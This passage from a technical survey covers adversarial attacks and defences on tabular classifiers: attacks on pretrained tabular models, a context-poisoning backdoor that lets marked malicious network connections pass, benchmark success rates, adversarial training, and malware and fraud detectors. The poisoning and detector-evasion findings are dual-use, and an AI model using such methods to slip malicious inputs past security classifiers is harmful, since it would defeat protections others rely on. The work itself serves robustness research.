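| Intensive care | Random forest | 11.0 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 11.9 |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 35.7 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 60.8 |

The pretrained models made reasonable substitutes for attacking trees, and on the intensive-care data they were the best ones for XGBoost. Elsewhere, at least one specialised network did better, but which one varied with the dataset, so an attacker would not know in advance which to pick. A pretrained model needs no training or tuning, only some labelled rows.

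Adversarial rows computed on VIME, one of the specialised networks, left the forest with a robust accuracy of 6.5% on credit requests, while a direct attack left it with 27.5%. The direct attack on a forest uses only the genetic search, which evidently missed many rows that an attack using VIME's gradient could find. An evaluation of a tree model should therefore include rows transferred from another model as well as a direct search.

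A strong attack requires more than knowing which pretrained model the target uses. When the attacker ran TabPFNv2 on credit data with the target's exact context, robust accuracy fell to 9.2%. Robust accuracy was 32.6% when the attacker used a different sample of 10,000 rows from the same source, and 46.0% with only a tenth of the target's context. For these models, the context does much of what trained weights do in other networks, and keeping it private provides some protection.

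In a later study, Nassiri and colleagues attacked two newer models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, through the same kind of substitute they used for XGBoost. Against TabPFN-2.5, the attack beat random noise by up to 54 percentage points on N-BaIoT and 38 on CIC-IDS2017. But on CIC-IDS2017 at a budget of 0.5, random noise changed TabICL's predictions almost as often as the attack did.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* bases its attacks on how each model reaches its prediction and uses no gradients. TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if it took a weighted vote among a handful of context rows, so flipping the labels of the rows with the most weight corrupts the vote. TabICLv2 behaves as if it compared the new row with the average of each class, so distorting the distances between rows does more damage. An attacker who can alter the context has a much easier task than one who can only alter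 the row being classified. In tests by Nassiri and colleagues, planting a marker and a false "harmless" label in 10 of 2,000 context rows made TabPFN-2.5 pass 95.9% of malicious CIC-IDS2017 connections that carried the marker.

### Rewriting the context as a defence

The context can also serve the defender. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* proposes adversarial in-context learning, which applies the idea of adversarial training to the context and leaves the model's weights alone:

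1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as its context.
3. Put the attacked rows back in place of the originals, with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, then split the context again and repeat, for up to 20 rounds.

Every attack starts from the original row, so no row moves further than the defence budget of 0.3. The researchers compared this with adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights instead. The table gives robust accuracy under CAA when the defence also used CAA to make its examples.

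| Data | Model | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Rewritten context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 41.2 |
| Credit | TabICL | 10.2 | 20.4 | 39.6 |
| Web | TabPFNv2 | 25.2 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
| Web | TabICL | 20.2 | 22.6 | 75.6 |
| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 31.1 | 51.5 |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 30.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 |

Rewriting the context worked much better than changing the weights, and it barely affected the models' accuracy on unaltered rows of the attacked class. The best specialised networks were still more robust after ordinary adversarial training. TabTransformer, for example, kept a robust accuracy of 69.9% on credit requests. Their results varied a lot, however, and TabNet no longer recognised any rows of the attacked class on that dataset, even without an attack. The paper gives conflicting figures for STG's robust accuracy on credit requests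 after adversarial training, 81.5% in the introduction and 13.4% in the results.

How well the defence works depends on the attack used to build it. Making the adversarial examples with CAPGD alone takes less compute, and on web addresses it raised TabPFNv2's robust accuracy under CAPGD from 47.6% to 94.7%. Under CAA, however, the same model's robust accuracy was 25.9%, almost the same as with no defence.

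## How often the attack succeeds and how far it moves a row

Most studies so far use a few datasets and their own settings, so their success rates are hard to compare. *TabAttackBench*, published in final form in November 2025, runs FGSM and four other attacks on eleven datasets and four kinds of model under the same rules.

### Eleven datasets and one budget

Eight of the datasets have 5 to 50 features, all numerical, and cover subjects such as particle collisions, speech sounds, wines and breast tumours. The other three mix numerical and categorical features. Adult has 6 numerical features and 99 one-hot columns, COMPAS (criminal justice records) has 8 and 50, and Electricity has 7 and 7.

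The researchers applied min–max scaling and trained a logistic regression, a neural network with two hidden layers, and two transformers for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. They used the same training settings throughout instead of tuning each model, and some of the models are weak. Accuracy ranged from 63.7% for logistic regression on Higgs, a particle physics dataset, to 97.4% on the breast tumour data.

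FGSM, BIM and PGD each ran with seven values of the budget ε from 0.01 to 1, and BIM and PGD took ten steps of ε/10. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method look for the smallest change to a row that changes the classifier's prediction. Random noise served as a control.

For the detailed comparison, the researchers set ε = 0.3 for the three signed attacks. For each dataset and model, they found the budget at which the success rate stopped rising, then used the most common value. The choice was therefore based on what it takes to fool these models, not on what an attacker could plausibly change. On the loan row, ε = 0.3 allows changes of 21.6 years in age, 150,000 in income and 1.2 past defaults.

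### Where one step is enough

The table gives the attack's success rate, in percent, for some of the 44 pairings of dataset and model. The success rate is the share of all attacked rows that the model gets wrong after the attack. The second column gives the share it got wrong before the attack.

| Data and model | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
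| Higgs, logistic regression | 36.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 47.5 |
| Higgs, neural network | 27.7 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Speech sounds, logistic regression | 29.1 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 54.5 | 99.9 | 29.1 | 30.6 |
| Speech sounds, FT-Transformer | 20.0 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 41.9 | 34.3 |
| Breast tumours, FT-Transformer | 2.6 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 56.1 | 35.1 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
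| Adult, neural network | 16.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 24.1 | 21.7 |
| COMPAS, FT-Transformer | 31.4 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 50.7 | 47.8 |

On logistic regression, FGSM and BIM had the same success rate to four decimal places on all eleven datasets, as the theory predicts, because one signed step is already the best possible attack on a linear model. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM and PGD on models of Lending Club loans and let the attacks change only features an applicant can change. They found that training a model on one gradient-based attack protected it well against others of the same family, which would make sense if these attacks find similar changes.

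PGD did slightly worse than FGSM on several of the benchmark's linear models because of its settings. The random start can move a feature as much as ε in the wrong direction, and ten steps of ε/10 then only return it to its original value. Ignoring clipping, a feature uses three quarters of the budget on average over all possible starts, whereas steps of 2ε/10 would have let it use the full budget from any start.

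FGSM did worse against neural networks, but in 20 of the 33 pairings that involved a neural network or a transformer, it still beat both BIM and PGD or came within one percentage point of the better one. The other 13 include all three models on Higgs and both transformers on the speech sounds, where FGSM was behind by more than 20 points.

A single step can overshoot. On Higgs, FGSM did best at a budget of only 0.07, and moving every feature further made the attack worse. BIM had a similar problem on FT-Transformer, where its success rate at the largest budget fell from about 35% to almost nothing on the breast tumour dataset and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE, another physics dataset. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so a falling success rate means that the search is missing changes that would work. When the researchers reran BIM with smaller steps and twice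 as many of them, the drop disappeared.

DeepFool matched or beat FGSM in 37 of the 44 pairings, but the comparison was unequal because DeepFool could move features further. Against logistic regression on the speech sounds, FGSM is optimal, so its 66.1% is the most that any attack can reach while moving no feature by more than 0.3. DeepFool's 99.9% must include rows in which some feature moved further. DeepFool was not reliable on every linear model. On jm1, a dataset of software measurements, it reached 34.4% against logistic regression, while FGSM reached 95.7%. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 may have kept DeepFool from crossing the decision boundary.

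### Rows that were already wrong

These success rates include the mistakes the model makes without an attack. Carlini and Wagner's method scored 19.25% against logistic regression on jm1, with changes of average length zero. The model's accuracy on that dataset is 80.75%, so the whole 19.25% is ordinary error. The preprint of *TabAttackBench* lists ε = 0 as a baseline, but the success formula does not subtract that baseline.

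A fairer figure counts only rows that the model classified correctly to begin with. If rows that start out wrong stay wrong, which a step away from the true class makes very likely, the correction is

(reported rate − error before attack) / (1 − error before attack)

| Data, model and attack | Reported rate | Error before attack | Rate among correct rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| jm1, logistic regression, Carlini and Wagner | 19.3% | 19.3% | 0% |
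| Adult, neural network, FGSM | 29.9% | 16.6% | 15.9% |
| Speech sounds, logistic regression, FGSM | 66.1% | 29.1% | 52.1% |
| Breast tumours, FT-Transformer, FGSM | 35.1% | 2.6% | 33.3% |

The correction matters most where the model is poor and the attack weak. On Adult it nearly halves the figure.

### Four measures of a change

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, by mostly the same team, lists seven properties that an inconspicuous change to a row should have. The benchmark uses the four that are easiest to turn into numbers:

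- **Distance** ("proximity") is the Euclidean length of the change.
- **Features changed** ("sparsity") is the share of the model's inputs that differ from the original, however slightly.
- **Deviation** is the share of altered rows that are outliers. A row is an outlier if its Mahalanobis distance from the average row, which takes into account how columns vary together, exceeds a statistical threshold.
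- **Sensitivity** divides each numerical change by the standard deviation of its column and adds up the results, so a change to a narrow column counts for more.

The loan row illustrates these measures. The invented table's standard deviations, given earlier, are 12 years, 30,000 and 0.5 defaults. Suppose the averages are 45 years, 60,000 and 0.3 defaults, and the three columns vary independently. The original row then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.50, and the usual 5% threshold for three features is 2.80. The last column of the table gives the shortest change to the numerical columns that reaches the decision boundary, which DeepFool searches for.

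| | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Shortest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New income | 100,000 | 200,000 | 77,500 |
| Approval probability | 0.602 | 0.856 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.2 | 0.577 | 0.069 |
| Inputs changed | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.47 | 4.90 | 1.27 |
| Sensitivity | 3.07 | 8.8 | 1.29 |

At ε = 0.3 the altered row is an obvious outlier, mainly because its income is almost five standard deviations above average. At ε = 0.1 the attack still gets the loan approved, and the altered row is slightly closer to the average than the original.

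In the benchmark, FGSM at ε = 0.3 changed 82% to 100% of the features on the eight numerical datasets. On Adult and COMPAS, at least 96% of its successful adversarial rows were outliers, except against the neural network on Adult, where 73% were.

| Data and model | Attack | Inputs changed | Distance | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, neural network | FGSM | 93.7% | 1.30 | 100% |
| | DeepFool | 68.0% | 0.02 | 15.0% |
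| Speech sounds, neural network | FGSM | 100% | 0.66 | 71.2% |
| | DeepFool | 78.7% | 0.23 | 4.6% |
| Breast tumours, neural network | FGSM | 99.6% | 1.47 | 100% |
| | DeepFool | 96.8% | 0.48 | 81.5% |
| COMPAS, FT-Transformer | FGSM | 11.3% | 0.69 | 100% |
| | DeepFool | 7.8% | 0.17 | 29.1% |

The researchers conclude that DeepFool best balances success and subtlety, and that FGSM, BIM and PGD are effective but conspicuous. The ranking is probably right, but a fixed budget exaggerates the gap. FGSM moves every row a distance of roughly ε√n, so most of its 1.30 distance on Higgs comes from choosing ε = 0.3 when 0.07 is enough to fool the model. A fairer test would give FGSM the smallest budget that works on each row. For the numerical columns of the loan row, that budget is 0.046, which gives a distance of 0.080, compared with 0.069 for the shortest change that works.

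The benchmark also combines the four measures into a single score with a harmonic mean, where lower means less visible. A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low. On Adult, FGSM against TabTransformer changes only 5% of the 105 inputs, so it gets a better score than random noise (0.040 versus 0.045) even though 99.6% of its rows are outliers.

The sensitivity figures are smaller than the formula allows, and they seem to have been divided by the number of changed inputs. Against the neural network on Adult, FGSM has a sensitivity of 1.04 and PGD only 0.10. Multiplying each by the number of inputs the attack changed, about 5 and 54, gives 5.4 and 5.3. PGD therefore probably spreads about the same total over more inputs, although the researchers describe it as gentler with narrow columns on mixed data.

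### Why PGD changed categories and FGSM didn't

Against the three neural models, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool left the one-hot columns almost unchanged, while PGD changed about half of them. The researchers infer that most attacks tend to change mainly numerical features and that PGD's projection suits one-hot columns.

Neither half of that explanation fits how the attacks work. FGSM moves every input with a nonzero slope by the same amount, so it doesn't favor some of them over others. PGD's projection only clips each input to its budget, and BIM clips in the same way without changing the categories. In this benchmark, BIM and PGD differ only in PGD's random start.

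PGD's random start could by itself produce the reported share of all inputs changed. Suppose the gradient is exactly zero at every one-hot column. PGD first adds a random number between −0.3 and 0.3 to each column, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Clipping undoes the change when a column at 0 gets a negative number or a column at 1 gets a positive one. Half of the columns therefore stay changed, and later steps don't move them because their gradient is zero. The table compares this prediction with the reported share.

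| Data | Prediction: all numerical, half of the one-hot columns | PGD, neural models | Random noise, neural models | FGSM, neural models | FGSM and PGD, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 52.9% | 51.8–53.0% | 52.1–52.3% | 4.7–5.0% | 42.9% |
| COMPAS | 56.9% | 54.6–56.7% | 53.9–54.3% | 10.6–11.5% | 56.5% |
| Electricity | 75.0% | 74.9–75.2% | 74.7–74.9% | 49.8–49.9% | 72.2% |

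PGD's figures match the prediction and almost match those of random noise, which doesn't use the model. Logistic regression is a useful check because its slopes are not zero. With that model, PGD's later steps outweigh its random start, and it changes exactly as many inputs as FGSM does.

A zero gradient would also explain FGSM's result. Clipping could explain it only if it cancelled the moves of all 99 one-hot columns in Adult at once, for nearly every row. No gradient would reach these columns if the software first converted them to integer indices for an embedding table. This is plausible for the transformers, but it would apply to the plain neural network only if the benchmark also feeds it categories as indices.

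The results for Carlini and Wagner's method also suggest this. It raised the error of FT-Transformer on COMPAS from 31.4% to 50.7% with changes whose average length rounds to zero. If the software drops decimals when converting to whole numbers, a 1 that has become 0.999999 turns into 0 and the row loses that category. All of this is inference from the published numbers. Printing the gradients, or running PGD without its random start, would settle it.

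If the inference is right, the benchmark contains no evidence that PGD can attack categories, and rounding would undo its changes to the one-hot columns. The researchers' definition of a permitted change allows only valid substitutions in categorical columns, but none of the five attacks enforces this or any other validity rule. The success rates are therefore upper estimates of what an attacker could do with these methods on similar rows.

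### When a single step fails

A low success rate for FGSM can also be misleading. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University (Scholten, 2026), compared the pretrained model TabPFN with logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and small neural networks. Scholten counted success only among rows that the model had classified correctly.

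On artificial tables with five features, TabPFN looked clearly more robust than the linear models under FGSM once ε passed 0.5 standard deviations. This advantage disappeared under PGD with five steps and five random restarts. TabPFN was also harder to fool than any of the neural networks with FGSM but, averaged over the budgets, easier to fool than any of them with PGD. Evidently, FGSM's signed step had followed a gradient that pointed the wrong way on TabPFN.

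Even PGD can miss most of the changes that would succeed. Scholten attacked 142 test rows from the breast tumour data that the benchmark uses, with 20 steps and 10 restarts. Scholten ran the attack once directly on TabPFN and once on logistic regression, then passed the rows that succeeded against logistic regression to TabPFN.

| ε, in standard deviations | Rows that fooled TabPFN directly | Rows that fooled logistic regression | Share of the latter that also fooled TabPFN |
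|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 39 | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 94 | 96.8% |
| 1 | 56 | 133 | 97.0% |

At ε = 0.5, about 91 rows altered using the simplest model in the study fooled TabPFN, while a direct attack with full access to TabPFN produced only 24 that did. The direct attack alone would have made TabPFN look about four times as hard to fool as logistic regression.

The pattern held on Spambase, a dataset of e-mails, where Scholten used FGSM throughout because PGD took about 16 times as long on TabPFN. At ε = 0.25, FGSM succeeded on 404 of 1,151 test rows when applied directly to TabPFN. It succeeded on 825 when applied to logistic regression, and 96.5% of those altered rows also fooled TabPFN. The pattern did not hold on Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, where only 45.5% of the rows that fooled logistic regression at the same ε also fooled TabPFN. Two other datasets yielded too few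 successful attacks to judge.

Scholten did not restrict the perturbed rows to valid ranges, so a tumour measurement could become negative. The comparison still shows that FGSM's failure on a model is weak evidence of robustness, and that a transfer attack from logistic regression can check robustness with little compute.

### Can a changed row go unnoticed?

The researchers who built the benchmark have described changes to table rows both as easy to notice and as minor. *Investigating Imperceptibility* compares an altered photograph of a koala with an altered medical record and says people can easily notice the change to the record. The benchmark opens with an altered loan application and calls the changes minor yet realistic. In that example, the applicant's age falls from 64 to 58.6, the loan amount nearly doubles from 2,384 to 4,606 marks, and the duration goes from 24 to 31.3 months,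 a term few lenders offer.

Neither paper tests either view on people. No one seems to have asked loan officers or doctors to pick out the attacked rows, so the four measures are guesses about what they would notice. Ballet and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that experts check the most important columns.

Three of the four measures also assume that the lender can see the original row, which is often false. Distance, the number of changed features and sensitivity all compare the altered row with the original, but a lender usually sees only the row that the applicant submits. It wouldn't know that an income of 100,000 was originally 50,000. If the lender does have the original value, say on a payslip, a single altered column reveals the change, and the size of the change makes little difference.

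Deviation is the only one of these measures that a program can compute from the submitted row alone, so it can serve as a crude detector. At ε = 0.3 it would catch nearly all of FGSM's rows on most of the datasets, but it would also flag real rows. When Carlini and Wagner's method attacked logistic regression, it left the rows of jm1 unchanged, yet 15.5% of the rows it counted as successes were outliers. On the speech sounds the figure was 6.7%. The model had misclassified these real rows, which may make them more unusual than most, but a lender who rejected every outlier would still turn away some honest applicants. The detector would also miss the loan row at ε = 0.1.

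## Training classifiers on attacked rows

A lender who cannot reliably spot altered applications can instead train the model to classify them correctly. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the training rows, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on the altered rows. FGSM made this computationally practical because it needs only one step per row.

### The mixed loss

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted average of two losses, one for the original input and one for its attacked version:

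J̃ = α·J(x, y) + (1 − α)·J(x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α to 0.5, so the ordinary loss and the loss on attacked inputs counted equally. It also recomputed the attacked inputs at every training step, because each change to the weights alters which inputs fool the model. For the loan row at ε = 0.1, the ordinary loss is 0.535 and the loss after the unclipped step is 1.033, so the training loss for this row would be their average, 0.784.

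For logistic regression, the attacked loss has a simple formula. The signed step always moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, towards the wrong class. The loss on the attacked row is therefore

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − yz))

This resembles ℓ1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. In adversarial training, however, the penalty is inside the loss and fades when the model is confidently right. For a row with yz = 10 and the loan model's ‖w‖₁ of 9.4, the attack at ε = 0.1 raises the loss from 0.00005 to 0.00012, while an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 would add 0.94 to the loss on every row. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network trained well on attacked digits at ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on its first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left it stuck at over 5% error on the training set.

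The formula also shows problems with using plain FGSM to train a tabular classifier. The sum includes 1.9 for the mortgage and employment weights, although a step of 0.1 in those columns never gives a valid row. Training therefore shrinks useful weights to stop an impossible attack. With separate limits for each column, the penalty becomes ε(R₁|w₁| + … + Rₙ|wₙ|). If the applicant can only overstate income by 10,000 and clear one default, the penalty is 0.83, and past defaults account for 0.75 of it.

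The other problem is that the attacked row keeps its original label. Using it at ε = 0.1 trains the model to refuse the applicant even with an income of 100,000, which may be wrong if the applicant really earns that much.

On the MNIST digits, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM, the attack used in training, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under FGSM, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. The error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network and a different rule for when to stop training.

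When the trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. It also resisted a transfer attack, misclassifying 19.6% of the attacked digits computed on the original network. But all of these tests used a single signed step, and later work found two ways such a test can mislead.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs attacked with FGSM and found that it was more accurate on attacked photographs (86.2% to 88.7%) than on ordinary ones (76.6%). They call this label leaking. A single signed step based on the true label changes the image so predictably that the network can infer the label from the change.

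The 2014 MNIST classifier was later found to show the same effect, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test digits. That was too few to raise accuracy on attacked digits above accuracy on ordinary ones, so nobody had noticed.

Labels could leak even more easily in a table with 0/1 columns. If having a mortgage always raises a network's approval score, as in the loan model, a clipped step of 0.1 turns a 0 into 0.1 on rows labelled "reject" and a 1 into 0.9 on rows labelled "approve". Either value reveals the label. Rounding the column to 0 or 1 before training would prevent this leak.

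The remedy for images is an attack that doesn't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues got their best results by stepping towards the least likely class. A network trained this way had an accuracy of 72% to 76% under FGSM, compared with 37% to 41% without adversarial training and 40% to 43% when the training attack stepped away from the predicted class. With two classes, as in most of the tables described so far, stepping towards the least likely class is the same as stepping away from the predicted one. The method's success on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, is therefore little evidence that it would work on loan data.

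Even without label leaking, training on single-step attacks gave little protection against attacks that take repeated steps. At a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, training on single steps towards the least likely class raised accuracy against one such step from 29.5% to 73.9%, but accuracy against many such steps rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The other failure happens suddenly, partway through training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts. The network trained with plain FGSM was 85.2% accurate on ordinary photographs and 0.00% accurate under PGD, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. When they started each signed step from a random point within ε of the photograph and made the step slightly longer, accuracy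 under PGD was 46.1% after 12 minutes of training. Training on seven steps of PGD reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) describe a run that collapsed around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They traced this to a loss of local linearity, without which a single signed step can miss the worst change. Training favors a network whenever the step fails to raise its loss, and the step can fail because the loss curves sharply, even if the network is not robust. The lender's model in which extra income stops helping at 0.15 resists a single step in the same way.

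Their tests also showed that the random start only postpones the problem. It raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. The random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller. When the researchers stopped both runs before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with the random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%. Their repair, GradAlign, penalises the network if its gradient at an image points in a different direction from the gradient at a random point nearby.

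*SORA* (2026) groups the many fixes for catastrophic overfitting into random starts, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties on the loss. Explanations of the overfitting also differ. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network loses features shared between classes as it overfits, while *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the attack pattern as a trigger that the network learns to respond to.

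The most recent comparison is in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026). The table gives percent accuracy at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Each method's figure comes from the point in training when the network best withstood PGD, which is why plain FGSM training doesn't score zero.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
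|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| GradAlign (2020) | 47.99 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| NuAT (2021) | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| LIET (2025) | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| Pan's method (2026) | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| Repeated steps, averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

The best single-step methods now match multi-step training with about half the compute. Pan found that during a collapse the weights drift in a direction that hardly changes the training loss, while a running average of the weights stays robust. Pan's method therefore resets the weights to that average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. None of its four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, compared with two of four without the reset. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true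 collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts too.

All of these experiments on label leaking and collapse used images. The closest evidence on tables comes from Niewzwaag and colleagues, who found that credit models trained on one gradient attack also withstood others of its family, which is the opposite of a collapse. Logistic regression can't collapse this way, because one signed step is already the worst change within the budget. A neural network for tables could, and tabular studies often use large budgets, which made a collapse more likely on images, although budgets on pixels and on scaled columns are hard to compare.

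NuAT's results are a further reason for caution, since it came close to the top on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM training on the other two datasets. Anyone who trains a tabular network on single-step attacks can check for a collapse by running PGD on held-out rows after each epoch. The check needs enough steps, because in one of Pan's collapsed networks, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network.

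### Malware detectors trained on altered programs

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested adversarial training on binary features. They labelled a Windows program harmless if no scanner on the VirusTotal service flagged it, and malicious if more than half did. They used 19,000 of each, 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The detector was a neural network with 22,761 binary inputs and three hidden layers of 300 units each.

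The researchers trained one network normally and five on altered malware. Four of the five used their own attacks: repeated FGSM with fixed rounding (dFGSM), the same with random rounding (rFGSM), bit gradient ascent (BGA) and bit coordinate ascent (BCA). Each took 50 steps, with a step size of 0.02 for the FGSM versions. The fifth used the method of Grosse and colleagues. In every batch, they replaced the malicious programs with altered versions and left the harmless ones unchanged, since the author of a harmless program has no reason to make it look malicious.

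The evasion rate in the table is the percentage of 3,800 malicious test programs that each network labelled harmless, including programs it missed without any attack.

| Network trained on | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
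| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse and colleagues | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Four of the five attacks got nearly all malware past the ordinary network. Training on random rounding held evasion to 7.0% or less against all four of the researchers' own attacks, but the outside attack succeeded 35.0% of the time. Every network withstood the attack it trained on, so testing against only that attack would have been misleading. The network trained on fixed rounding missed only 6.4% of programs altered by its own attack but 99.2% of those altered by the outside one. This resembles catastrophic overfitting, but that is a failure of single-step training, and the training attack here took 50 steps.

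Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the success of random rounding to the variety of malicious vectors it produces in training. They estimated that it produced about four times as many different vectors as ordinary training, while bit coordinate ascent (BCA) produced no more than ordinary training. That fits the weakness of the BCA network, though one network per method is too few to establish a general rule.

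The robust network's overall accuracy was only slightly lower, at 91.3% instead of 91.9%, but the share of harmless programs labelled malicious rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. On a computer with 1,000 harmless programs, that means 36 more false alarms.

### Gains and costs on five tables

For TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues trained more than 200 models on the five datasets listed at the start, using five neural architectures and seven defences. One defence was adversarial training, and the other six added artificial rows to the training data. Generative models produced the rows for five of those six. The sixth, Cutmix, combined half the features of one real row with half the features of another from the same class. Simonetto's team also used artificial rows together with adversarial training. They tested every model with CAA, the attack that combines repaired gradient steps with a genetic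 search.

The next table shows the effect of adversarial training alone. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all unaltered test rows that the model classified correctly. "Class recognised" is the same share for only the attacked class, such as loans that the lender should refuse. Robust accuracy is the share of that class that the model classified correctly under attack.

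| Data | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Class recognised | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | TabTransformer | 63.3 → 59.0 | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 |
| Credit | RLN | 64.1 → 62.8 | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 |
| Credit | VIME | 64.5 → 65.1 | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| Credit | STG | 64.6 → 78.8 | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 |
| Credit | TabNet | 65.6 → 79.9 | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
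| Web addresses | TabTransformer | 94.0 → 93.1 | 93.6 → 93.9 | 8.9 → 56.7 |
| Web addresses | STG | 92.0 → 86.2 | 93.3 → 94.3 | 58.0 → 90.0 |
| Web addresses | TabNet | 94.6 → 70.0 | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 |
| Intensive care | TabTransformer | 81.0 → 79.4 | 75.5 → 77.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 77.7 → 10.4 | 79.7 → 98.4 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN much harder to attack but lowered their ordinary accuracy by one to four points. The paper's figures include exceptions to its claim that adversarial training helped in every case. STG, for example, became much easier to attack on credit requests.

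Neither ordinary nor robust accuracy is reliable by itself. TabNet's ordinary accuracy on credit requests rose to 79.9% because the trained model approved nearly everyone, and about 80% of the requests in that dataset deserve approval. On the intensive-care records, TabNet looked robust because it predicted death for nearly every patient, and an attack can't change the output of a model that always predicts the attacked class. With artificial rows from one of the generators, an adversarially trained TabNet reached 100% robust accuracy on credit requests by refusing all of them. Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models like this out of their main figures and report them in an appendix.

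Adding artificial rows to adversarial training usually improved robust accuracy. Adversarial training alone gave the best robust accuracy in only 4 of 20 pairings of dataset and model, while Cutmix, the simplest method, was best in 7. But some of the gains came from refusing more applicants. On credit requests, adding rows from the CTGAN generator raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained STG from 12.1% to 81.2%, but the model classified only 50.5% of all requests correctly. These two results may also explain the conflicting figures for STG in the study of pretrained models.

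On the malware table, all the models were robust with or without adversarial training. Attacking them was very slow because most of the 24,222 features appear in each of the table's rules.

### Attacking the fields that a fraudster controls

In fraud detection, the attacker controls a few raw fields, and the model reads many columns that software computes from them. Melo, Bravo and colleagues at the fraud detection company Feedzai worked on such a model, with about 250 computed columns, in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). Suppose the payments on a card in the last hour total 1,200, including one of 100. If the fraudster cuts that payment to 50, the hourly total has to fall to 1,150. FGSM would change the total directly, which could give a value that no single payment can produce.

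Their training loop therefore attacks the raw fields and carries each change through to the computed columns:

1. Pick some of the fraudulent payments in the training data.
2. Search for changes to the amount, time, card, location or network that lower the fraud score most, within a total cost.
3. Recompute the columns that depend on the changed fields.
4. Add the altered payments to the training data with the label "fraud", and continue training.
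5. Attack held-out payments to measure progress, and repeat.

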